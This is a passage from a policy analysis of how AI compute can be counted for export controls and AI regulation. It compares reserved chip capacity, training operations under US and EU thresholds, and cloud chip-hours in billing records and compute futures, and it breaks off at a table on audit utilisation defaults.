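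One buyer can't avoid a pooled limit by setting up three subsidiaries at the same data centre. But a small Chinese start-up that rents 50 chips could push an operator over the limit because of what other tenants have rented. If a lease declaration lists each customer's capacity and ultimate parent, readers can total the figures for each buyer or for the whole pool.

Clouds commonly assign chips from shared pools. A customer may be entitled to run 100 chips at a time, while the provider's scheduling software can assign it any of 10,000. Its reserved capacity is 100 chips, but a strict reader could take "access" to mean all 10,000. This may be another reason to give covered customers their own machines.

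### Linked data centres

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", because a limit on each building alone would be easy to avoid. Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as linked if their network lets them pool resources, share work and keep copies of each other's data, so that they operate "as a unified whole". The connection can be digital. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta, each site supplies 6.3 million TPP, and whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether the two sites are linked.

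This goes further than the 2006 computer controls, which did not combine processors on a local network. It also makes an auditor's work harder, because the auditor needs to know how traffic and stored data move between sites as well as how many chips each site has. Most large clouds connect their sites somehow, and the links range from weak, such as copying a backup from one site to another, to strong, such as scheduling a single training run across both. For links between those extremes, two honest operators could reach different totals for similar networks.

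The definition also describes facilities, but customers can connect facilities themselves. A company might rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated providers and write software that passes training results between them over the internet. The providers don't balance workloads with each other, and may not know about each other. Only a generous reading of the definition would treat their buildings as a unified whole, even though the customer uses them as a single, slow system.

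### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. The bureau says it exempted them because they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because some of the largest Chinese technology companies run shops and social networks. It also changes what the 12 million figure measures.

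Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand, uses 1,500 of them to recommend products and trains a language model on the other 500. If the exemption removes only the chips used for recommendations, the count is 7.9 million TPP and the operator is below the threshold. If the retailer then moves another 300 chips to the language model, the count rises to 12.7 million, even though the contract, the chips and the bill haven't changed.

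An auditor can check the size of this lease from the contract, but not whether the exemption applies. The provider may not know what software a customer runs, and a recommender can look much like other AI work from outside, since it also involves training large models and running them for many users. The provider could accept the customer's word, require separate machines for exempt work, or monitor the workloads. Accepting the customer's word leaves little protection against a false declaration, and monitoring would intrude on the customer's business, which a capacity limit otherwise avoids.

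Time-sharing is harder still. If the retailer's 2,000 chips recommend products by day and train a language model by night, the exempt share is 100% at noon and zero at midnight. A limit on capacity at any one moment would count all 31.7 million TPP at night, while an average over the day would count perhaps half. The simplest declaration would state the full reserved capacity first, then any exempt part on a separate line with the evidence for it. If the exempt figure turned out to be wrong, an inspector could still compare the full capacity with the chip inventory.

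### A year and a week count the same

A customer that leases 758 H100s for a year and runs them at 40% utilisation performs about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, close to 10^25. With a one-week lease at the same utilisation, it performs 1.8 × 10^23. Both leases supply 12 million TPP, so a declaration in TPP alone would not distinguish them, although the first covers 6.6 million chip-hours and the second 127,000.

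The language model in the European Commission's worked example took an estimated 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. A customer just below the US threshold could perform that many in about 25 days and then start on another model. This is a loophole if the rule is meant to keep a customer from ever completing a training run of a certain size, because a capacity limit only delays the customer.

The delay may still matter a lot. To perform a year's operations in one week, the customer would need about 39,500 H100s, or 52 times the threshold. Frontier companies use large clusters because they want results in months, and a model that takes three years to train would probably be out of date by the time it was finished. A capacity limit holds back customers in a hurry, who are often the ones regulators worry about, more than patient customers or those that only want to run existing models for a steady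 number of users.

### The case for capacity

The best reason to use capacity in an export rule is that it can be known in advance. Before shipping, a chip supplier has to decide whether it needs a licence. At that point a contract may already assign a Chinese tenant 1,000 GPUs of a given model, which an official can convert to TPP in one step. Nobody knows yet how many operations the tenant will perform, and the number of chip-hours depends on whether the tenant renews. A rule that used either of those units would have to rely on forecasts or wait until the tenant had used the chips.

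Capacity is also fairly easy to audit when a customer rents particular machines. The auditor can read the contract, find the racks and count the chips. An independent laboratory can test the chips' ratings, as US rules already require for certain exports to China. The auditor doesn't need to see the customer's code or trust anyone's measurement of utilisation.

Declaring leases in TPP lets officials add them to shipments. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, in the Federal Register, already measures exported chips in TPP, and its conditions are meant partly to ensure that a destination country's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. A count of exported chips alone would leave rented ones out of that comparison. If a Chinese company owned 10,000 H200s and rented another 700 in Singapore, its capacity would be about 158 million TPP at home and 11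 million abroad, for a total of 169 million. The two figures can be added because both are rates, available at the same time.

### Where a reservation is hard to define

A customer that reserves 800 H100s and leaves half of them idle has the same declared capacity as one that uses them all. This is a fair objection to using capacity as a record of work done, but a much weaker one to using it as a limit, because the customer could start the idle chips at any moment.

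On-demand use is a more serious problem, since the customer reserves nothing and pays only for the time it uses machines. A customer might average 150 H100s over a month but use 900 for two hours one evening, so its average capacity would be 2.4 million TPP and its highest 14.2 million. The provider could declare the highest figure, but it would learn that figure only afterwards, which removes the main advantage of using capacity as the unit. It could instead set a ceiling on each account and declare that, since the ceiling is known in advance and software can enforce it. A customer that pays a provider for answers from a finished model is a harder case still, because no particular chips are assigned to it, even briefly.

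Ceilings also don't have to add up to the inventory. A provider with 10,000 chips might give each of 100 customers a ceiling of 200, on the assumption that few will reach it at once. The declared ceilings would then total 20,000 chips, twice the inventory, and an inspector would find a discrepancy even though the records were honest. The provider would have to declare ceilings separately from guaranteed reservations, which can't total more than the number of chips.

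If companies reported only the capacity they leased on the last day of each quarter, a customer could give up most of its chips that day and rent them again the next morning. Reporting the highest capacity leased in each period would prevent this. A month would be a practical period, and US-headquartered companies will soon have another reason to report monthly. The rule separately requires licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts US-headquartered companies that file monthly reports, as Stan explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

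Customers can also spread their leases across sites. Ten unlinked sites could each supply the same Chinese company with 700 H100s, or 11.1 million TPP, without exceeding the threshold. Together the 7,000 chips could perform nearly 9 × 10^25 operations a year at 40% utilisation. Training one model across ten distant sites would probably bring utilisation well below that, but the company could serve its users from separate sites with little loss. A regulator could see the whole arrangement only if every provider filed a declaration naming the customer's ultimate parent. At the Institute for Progress's central estimate, China's remote access would amount to about 1,300 times the threshold, so companies would have a lot of capacity to spread in this way.

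Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment on the rule. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for them to raise. It also calls the bureau's statements about the legality of some earlier data-centre deployments "contestable". Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags* that the rule does not stop Chinese companies from building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad. A tally made for this rule could therefore leave out some capacity in the country. They also cite reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

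## Operations performed: the US and EU rules on training compute

Under the US remote-access rule, a one-week lease and a one-year lease of the same chips count the same. Counting operations would distinguish them, because the total grows for as long as the chips are working. Governments have used such totals in AI rules since 2023, but they count operations for each AI model rather than each lease, so a cloud provider couldn't adopt their counting methods unchanged.

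### A total and a rate in one US order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. Companies had to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim wrote in April 2024 that no publicly known model had reached the higher threshold, but one appeared to have passed the lower one.

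The order also required companies to report large clusters. It set the threshold for these as a rate of 10^20 operations per second across machines in one data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at that threshold could perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at its peak rate, or in about 29 days at 40% utilisation.

With the cluster threshold, the government could learn of a huge cluster before anyone planned a reportable training run on it. The model threshold was still needed to cover developers who trained for longer on smaller clusters. For example, a group of 20,000 H100s has about a fifth of the reportable rate, but at 40% utilisation it performs 10^26 operations in roughly five months. The two figures also come from different people. A cluster's owner can work out its peak rate from the chips' specifications without knowing what any tenant runs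 on it.

The order also told the Commerce Department to have US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models with the potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own criteria, a model qualified only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of at least 10^20 OP/s. The five-month run on 20,000 H100s would have met the operations threshold but not the cluster threshold, so the provider would not have had to report it.

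A rule the department proposed in January 2024 would have required a provider that knew of such a training run to report the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the main type of AI chip. An official could have checked these facts against each other. For example, a run of 10^26 operations over 90 days on H100s would need about 32,500 chips at 40% utilisation, and the provider knows how many it rented out. But the provider would usually have had to get the number of operations from the customer. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

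### The EU threshold and its review in 2026

The EU's AI Act uses only the total number of operations. If a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train, regulators presume that it has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed this threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

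The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count operations and set two further thresholds. A training total above 10^23 operations is one sign that a model is general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model may take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

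As models have grown, the Commission has faced calls to change the 10^25 threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, advised raising it to 10^26 in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They argued that the current threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a threshold review among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

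The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. A law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), describes later deadlines for high-risk systems and several other amendments, but no new compute threshold. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties under the Act.

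The guidelines remain the EU's main instructions for counting operations. The Commission had not yet asked standards bodies to write a standard for general-purpose models when the European Parliament's research service last updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025) in October 2026.

### Counting from the hardware or from the model

Developers may choose either of two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the time, the peak rate and the utilisation. If a cluster contains several types of chip, the European Commission tells developers to average the peak rates, weighted by the number of each type. A cluster with 600 H100s and 400 GB200 GPUs has an average 16-bit peak of about 1,590 trillion OP/s. Using that rate for all 1,000 chips gives the right total number of operations if both types run for the same time at the same utilisation.

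The architecture-based method starts from the model and ignores the hardware. It multiplies the operations in one training pass by the number of passes. For many language models this reduces to a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, with repeats counted each time. The 6 is roughly the number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

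The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues would count only those, so a model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token has a P of 40 billion. An outsider who knew only the advertised size would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 15.

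Long documents cause an error in the other direction, because a model also does arithmetic to relate each token to earlier ones. Under a footnote in the guidelines, developers can neglect this work if the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the context length, the number of tokens the model processes at once. Practically every language model meets that condition. But the scaling laws paper that the guidelines cite (Kaplan et al., 2020) compares the context length with the model's width, which is typically in the thousands rather than the billions. By that stricter test, the short formula can omit substantial work when developers train on very long texts.

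### One model counted both ways

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, to apply both methods. It has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta also lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. With the chip's dense 16-bit peak and a utilisation of 40%, in the middle of the range that Meta reported, the hardware-based method gives:

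30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 operations

The results differ by about 16%, and both are far above the EU threshold. The GPU-hours may include interruptions and work outside the main training run, which could explain the gap. An outsider who didn't know the utilisation and used the 50% that the Commission assumes in its examples would get 5.5 × 10^25 operations, 45% more than the architecture-based estimate.

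Larger gaps are common. Erben and colleagues compared both methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. They recommended that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which would be about 4.1 × 10^25 for Llama. A large discrepancy could alert an auditor to undeclared work. The Commission didn't adopt their recommendation, so developers need to submit only one estimate.

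The Commission's example of a model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours shows why a second estimate helps. That model has only one billion parameters, so the architecture-based method would give the same 6.5 × 10^23 operations only if the developer had used about 108 trillion training tokens. The Commission lists at most 36 trillion for any other model in the annex, and even that much data would account for only a third of the hardware-based total. The utilisation may have been far below 50%, or the GPU-hours may have included other work, such as running a larger model to help train the small one, but the chip-hours alone aren't enough to tell which.

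Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, provided they document their assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 10.4 × 10^24, and the top of that range is over the threshold. This margin is tolerable for a rule that mainly sorts models by order of magnitude, but it would be large for a lease declaration, because a 30% error in a lease of 1,000 chips is equivalent to the work of 300 of them.

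### Which operations count toward a model

Before a developer can apply either method, it has to decide which compute to count toward the model's total. The European Commission's broad rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

The total includes operations used for the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another AI model. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the operations used to generate all 100. If it merges several models into one, it must count the training of each. It may leave out tests that don't improve the model, experiments that served only to teach its staff, the generation of publicly available synthetic data, and calculations repeated to save memory.

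The most important exception is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a company uses a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write one trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. The company then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including the new ones, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The student's official total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold. This total excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher.

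California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could reasonably calculate a smaller total for California than for the EU.

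New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10^26 figure, but added a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation computing cost more than $5 million, which would have closed part of the gap that the EU leaves. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. The version that takes effect in January 2027 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

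### Seven accounting principles

In February 2025, before any of these state laws had passed, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) set out seven principles that would make such totals harder to manipulate. The table lists the principles.

| Principle | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Count all the costs and compute behind the final system | A developer leaves out a teacher model, discarded runs or data preparation |
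| Exclude existing resources that are openly available | Records of how others made them are often unreliable, and anyone can use them |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | Developers who do more safety work would reach the threshold sooner |
| Allow reasonable estimates | A developer can't measure the work behind a closed model that it queries |
| Require itemised reports | Outsiders can't check exemptions and estimates without details |
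| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | A developer swaps compute for expensive human-made data, or the reverse |
| Update the thresholds and standards regularly | Changes in technology make old rules ineffective |

The paper's main concern is distillation, in which one model helps to train another. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it. The paper supports the Commission's draft guidelines on this point because they counted the training of teacher models, but the final guidelines don't count it.

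Exemptions can create loopholes, and Casper and colleagues tried to anticipate two. A developer could release a half-finished model to the public, then resume work on it and claim the earlier training as an open resource. They suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released in, for example, the previous six months. Several companies could also divide the training among themselves to keep each below the threshold, so Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer.

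The exemption for safety work is more contentious. Erben and colleagues advise against it because the same technique can make a model both safer and more capable, and regulators would often struggle to separate the two effects. Casper and colleagues recognise the difficulty and would make developers justify each exemption in an auditable report. Auditors would then have the heavy burden of judging the purpose of the work as well as its size.

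The RAISE Act originally covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so a developer could avoid the rules by staying below either one. Casper and colleagues instead want each threshold to trigger the rules independently.

A lease declaration could avoid most of these disputes by counting every operation on the leased chips, whether the customer was training a teacher model, running a failed experiment or testing for safety. The principles on estimates and itemised reports would still apply, because the provider would have to explain where its utilisation figures came from.

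### An operation at 4 bits counts the same as one at 16

The guidelines tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever the number format. Unlike TPP, the EU method gives shorter formats no less weight.

A customer can therefore change its total by changing formats. Suppose it leases 1,000 of the B200s in Nvidia's GB200 racks for 90 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they perform 7.8 × 10^24 operations. In 4-bit arithmetic, at the same utilisation, they perform 3.1 × 10^25. If all the work went into one model, the customer would be under the EU threshold in the first case and three times over it in the second. The lease supplies 40 million TPP in both. (Real utilisation would probably differ between the formats, which would alter the ratio.)

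Counting operations equally, whatever their precision, has some justification when the aim is to predict what a model can do. Erben and colleagues point out that a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, so a rule that counted each 32-bit operation twice would exaggerate the first model's abilities. But this comparison is weak evidence about 4-bit training, where rounding errors are much larger.

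Thresholds set as rates have the same problem. The 2023 order set its cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second but did not specify a number format. About 40,000 B200s would reach it in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 10,000 would be needed in 4-bit.

Operations are hard to define for some experimental models, which store each parameter in about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the short formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model, but they derive this number from the energy that the arithmetic uses. If regulators count every operation equally, including low-energy additions, the factor should fall much less. An agreement that used operations would have to choose between counting them equally and weighting them by energy use.

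### Who knows the number

A developer can quickly calculate 6 × P × D, but its cloud provider normally can't because it doesn't see the model or the training data. The provider knows which chips the customer used and for how many hours, so it can apply the hardware-based method if it estimates utilisation. Heim sees this as an advantage of compute thresholds, because a provider could check a customer's declared total from aggregate usage without looking at the customer's code or data.

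The check has limits even when the provider is honest. Erben and colleagues note that current tools can't measure each program's utilisation when several share a chip. The readings also don't distinguish 16-bit training from 8-bit work done for users on the same chip, although the two have different peak rates. It is also unclear whether the AI Act authorises regulators to demand usage data from cloud providers.

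Developers, too, may lack the information they need to count operations. A company that buys synthetic data from another company's closed model may know how many tokens it received but not the size of the model that generated them. Casper and colleagues would let the company estimate the operations from the market price of computing.

Even with perfect measurements, the total for a lease would not match the total for a model. Suppose a customer leases 10,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40% utilisation, performing about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. It uses half of these to train a new model, a fifth for experiments that fail and the rest to answer users' queries. The provider would declare 3.1 × 10^25 operations for the lease, while the customer would correctly report about 1.5 × 10^25 for the model under EU rules.

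The opposite mismatch is also possible. If the same developer split that training run evenly among three providers, each would supply only about 5 × 10^24 of the run's operations. Even if all three declarations named the customer, a regulator would need to know how much of each lease went into the model.

Developers can also tell in advance that a training run will cross the threshold, because they plan large runs in detail. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main run. A provider that rents out chips for general use has no such plan to consult.

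### Operations as a unit for leases

Of the three units, only operations measure how much computing the customer did. In a given number format, 10^25 operations are the same amount of arithmetic on A100s as on Rubins, so operations on different chips can be added together without converting to H100-equivalents. Idle chips add nothing to the total. An operation count gives a regulator the most direct evidence of whether a customer has done enough computing to train a large model.

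A large body of research on scaling laws also relates the number of operations used in training to a model's accuracy. Heim argues that this makes a compute threshold hard to evade, because a developer who uses fewer operations usually ends up with a weaker model.

The relationship changes over time, though. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held from June 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act, until December 2026, a developer could now match a 10^25-operation model of 2024 with about 10^24 operations. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that operation thresholds might quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Small amounts of training at the end can also matter. Erben and colleagues describe a model whose average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2 after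 a final stage of about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the number used in its earlier training.

These are good reasons to revise a threshold regularly, but not to use chip-hours or reserved capacity instead of operations. Better algorithms also let a customer do more with an hour on an H100.

A stronger objection to counting operations for leases is that most rules count only training. According to the same law journal article, answering queries to a popular model can eventually take several orders of magnitude more operations than training it did. A provider would have to either declare a total that mixes the two or find out what each customer was doing so that it could declare only training.

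The declared total also rises in proportion to utilisation. If two companies each lease 1,000 H100s, and one trains a model at 40% utilisation while the other answers queries at 5%, the first would declare eight times as many operations, although the second could start a training run the next day.

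## Chip-hours: cloud billing records and a proposal to audit them

Two leases of 1,000 H100s for the same period total the same number of chip-hours, regardless of how heavily the customers use the chips. An auditor could therefore start from the provider's billing records without estimating utilisation.

Some invoices give chip-hours almost directly and others hardly at all, depending on what the provider sells.

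| What the customer buys | What the invoice records | What else an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand machines | Machine type and running time | Number of chips in each machine |
| A reserved block | Machine type, quantity and dates | Number of chips in each machine |
| Interruptible machines | Machine type and charged time | Chips per machine, and logs of uncharged time |
| A fraction of a chip | Size of the fraction and running time | The rule for dividing the chip |
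| A whole site | Megawatts and dates | A list of the chips and their owner |
| Throughput from a model | Tokens or units of throughput | Internal records of the chips that ran the model |

### Hours, blocks and interruptible machines

Customers pay for an on-demand machine from when they start it until they switch it off. Heim and colleagues report that providers bill for these machines in steps ranging from seconds to hours. The bill usually counts machines, called instances, and one instance often contains eight chips. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a price survey, lists Google's eight-H100 instance at $88.49 an hour, or about $11.06 per chip. A lease of 1,000 H100s for 90 days would appear on such a bill as 270,000 instance-hours. A provider that declared this number as chip-hours would understate the lease by a factor of eight. Google avoids this problem for its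 own AI chips, called TPUs, by pricing them per chip-hour.

An auditor needs the metered quantity behind a charge because the amount billed is a poor guide to usage. The same survey found H100s renting for $1.38 to $12.29 an hour, so $1 million could pay for anywhere from 81,000 to 725,000 chip-hours. Cloud companies also give start-ups free credits, which can reduce the bill for thousands of hours of use to zero.

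With a reserved block, the customer pays for a set number of machines between set dates, whether or not it uses them. Amazon's Capacity Blocks, for example, let customers book a cluster for a future date and pay in advance. An auditor can calculate the chip-hours directly from the contract, including idle hours because the provider made the chips available. For some other reservations, Amazon's usage reports list unused hours on a separate line, so an auditor can see both what Amazon supplied and what the customer used.

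Some long-term commitments, however, don't reserve any chips. Under Amazon's Savings Plans, a customer promises to spend a set amount per hour for one or three years in return for a discount. An auditor can't tell from the commitment how many chips the customer will use, and so has to wait for the usage records.

Providers also sell spare machines at a discount and take them back at short notice when someone else will pay more. The billing records for these machines are split across many short sessions and can omit some of the time used. Amazon has traditionally waived the charge if it takes back a machine within the first hour. If it reclaimed 500 eight-chip machines after 50 minutes, the customer would have received about 3,300 chip-hours for free. Those chip-hours would still show up in the provider's allocation logs, which record the machines its software assigned to each customer.

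### Fractions, megawatts and tokens

Nvidia's software can split an H100 into as many as seven parts, which a provider can rent to different customers. If seven customers each use one part for ten hours, together they use ten chip-hours. Counting each part as a chip would give 70. Customers can also take turns on a chip without fixed shares. The provider could then divide each hour among them equally or by running time, as long as their shares total no more than one chip-hour.

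The largest contracts often give only a site's power in megawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. If cooling and other losses add 20%, each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, and a 100-megawatt site could hold about 65,000 of them. If the 100 megawatts covers only the servers, the site could hold about 78,000. Nvidia's GB200 racks draw roughly 120 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, so with the same 20% losses the site would hold about 50,000 of those GPUs. The contract therefore gives an auditor a rough upper limit on the number of chips, but not the chip-hours.

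Some of these contracts don't supply chips. Core Scientific, a data-centre company, leases buildings and power to the cloud provider CoreWeave, which installs its own chips. Core Scientific should declare no chip-hours under such a lease, and CoreWeave should declare the hours it sells to its customers.

Chip-hours are hardest to recover when customers buy a model's output. They may pay per token, or reserve throughput in units such as Microsoft's "provisioned throughput units", whose capacity in tokens depends on the model. At two operations per parameter per token, producing a billion tokens with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8.1 × 10^20 operations. H100s would need about 570 chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 4,550 at 5%, but the customer's bill would be the same.

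The provider knows how long its chips ran the model, but each chip answers many customers' queries at once. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes services that only give access to finished models. In a declaration, the provider could count the hours on these chips as its own use and list each customer's tokens separately, which would keep the hours consistent with its inventory.

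Providers also rent chips from each other. Microsoft, another cloud provider, was CoreWeave's biggest customer in 2024. If one provider leases 1,000 H100s to another for 90 days and the second rents them to a start-up, each invoice shows 2.16 million chip-hours. Adding the invoices gives 4.32 million, twice the number the chips could have supplied. To avoid double counting, the owner could declare the hours and the reseller could add only the name of the final customer.

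### What financial exchanges mean by a GPU-hour

In 2026, exchanges tried to define a GPU-hour precisely enough for people to trade contracts on its price. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later month, so an AI developer could use one to protect itself against rising rents. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out one contract for the H100 and another for the B200, each covering 730 GPU-hours, which is equal to using one chip for an average month. The 90-day lease of 1,000 H100s would correspond to about 2,960 contracts.

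CME Group's contracts settle in cash, so traders pay or receive the difference in price and nobody delivers any computing. A provider that buys or sells these contracts should leave them out of its lease declaration.

CME Group didn't try to convert B200-hours into H100-hours, and the companies that publish rental prices also report each chip model separately. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes separate indices for the H100, A100 and B200. Silicon Data, whose indices CME Group chose, publishes standardised hourly prices for those three chips and AMD's MI300X, according to 杨's news report *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*.

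CF Benchmarks defines its standard unit more narrowly, as an hour on a single H100 SXM rented on demand. Its index excludes the largest cloud companies' prices. The SXM is the version of the H100 that fits Nvidia's own server boards. It has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion OP/s, compared with about 756 trillion for the version on a PCIe card. A declaration of "H100-hours" that didn't specify the version could overstate a customer's computing power by 31% if PCIe cards were counted as SXMs.

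Price indices also have to separate chip-hours by contract type. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes tracking prices for terms from on-demand to five years. A lease declaration can count hours without this distinction, because a customer gets the same chip for an hour under any contract. But the contract type would interest a regulator, since a customer with a year-long reservation can plan a large training run, while one with interruptible machines may lose them before the run finishes.

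The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, isn't yet convinced that compute is standard enough to trade. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) asks what quality adjustments would make computing from different suppliers interchangeable. It also raises the possibility of contracts for a stated volume of tokens instead of hours on a chip. The agency's preliminary understanding is that private deals between two companies account for most of the market's value, which leaves few public prices for calculating an index.

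CME Group planned to start trading AI compute futures on October 5 but has postponed twice. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), another Chinese news report, puts the earliest start in 2027, after the regulator extended its review by at least 60 days. The report cites a finance professor's warning that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that CME and its rivals ICE and Architect have each chosen a different price benchmark.

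Lease declarations would avoid most of these difficulties. They need quantities instead of prices, and a government could require providers to show it their private contracts. But the market does not yet have a single definition of a GPU-hour that states could adopt.

### Theoretical and empirical compute budgets

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how much computing a customer's chips did. One, the "theoretical" compute budget, applies the hardware-based formula to the chips the provider assigned to the customer, with an assumed utilisation. It needs only billing records and the chips' specifications.

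An "empirical" budget uses measurements from the machines. AI chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute, although a provider may need the manufacturer's software to read them. The provider can also measure how quickly data moves in and out of a chip's memory, or how much electricity a machine uses. Power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider would have to calibrate estimates based on it for each type of machine.

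Heim and colleagues say theoretical budgets are mainly useful as an upper limit on the computation a customer could have done. The limit holds only if the provider assumes 100% utilisation. If it assumes 34%, a customer running at 50% does almost 50% more computation than the limit. A limit calculated from the chips' peak 16-bit speed also fails if the customer uses 8-bit numbers, which most recent chips process at least twice as fast.

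A footnote in *Governing Through the Cloud* gives an example. It estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations. The arithmetic doesn't quite work:

60,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

About 38,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 60,000 could do so in 57 days. In chip-hours, the threshold is about 83 million instead of the footnote's 130 million. An official who searched billing records for customers with 60,000 chips would miss a customer who could reach 10^26 operations in 90 days with 40,000.

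Interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers made Heim and colleagues confident that customers can't easily alter billing records. Customers can more easily falsify identifying details, such as addresses. So billing records are better evidence of how much computing a provider sold than of who bought it.

Measurements from inside the machines are less dependable. Only some providers collect them, and customers could change their software to distort the readings, though this would probably slow the software down. But the paper also notes that no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage. An auditor would have to examine the metering system before relying on its output.

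### A provisioning audit step by step

Avellar and Grunewald turn these ideas into a procedure called a compute provisioning audit, which they believe the US Bureau of Industry and Security could introduce within about a year. They wrote before the US remote-access rule of November 2026 and had a different restriction in mind, a limit on the total operations that foreign cloud providers could supply to non-US customers.

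The audit would cover only customers in places with a high risk of prohibited uses whose usage exceeds some threshold, such as a number of GPU-hours per quarter. If the threshold were in GPU-hours, the provider would use chip-hours to determine which customers to report, but would report their usage in operations.

The provider first collects its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, along with any measurements of utilisation or power. Suppose its records show that a customer leased 1,500 H100s for half a year, or 6.57 million chip-hours.

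It then converts the hours to operations with the hardware-based formula, using a default utilisation if it has no measurements. Avellar and Grunewald don't propose a value for the default. The table shows how four possible values change the number of operations calculated for this lease, and the number of H100s a customer could lease for half a year under an invented limit of 10^25 operations.

| Default utilisation | Operations declared for 1,500 H100s | H100s allowed under the limit |
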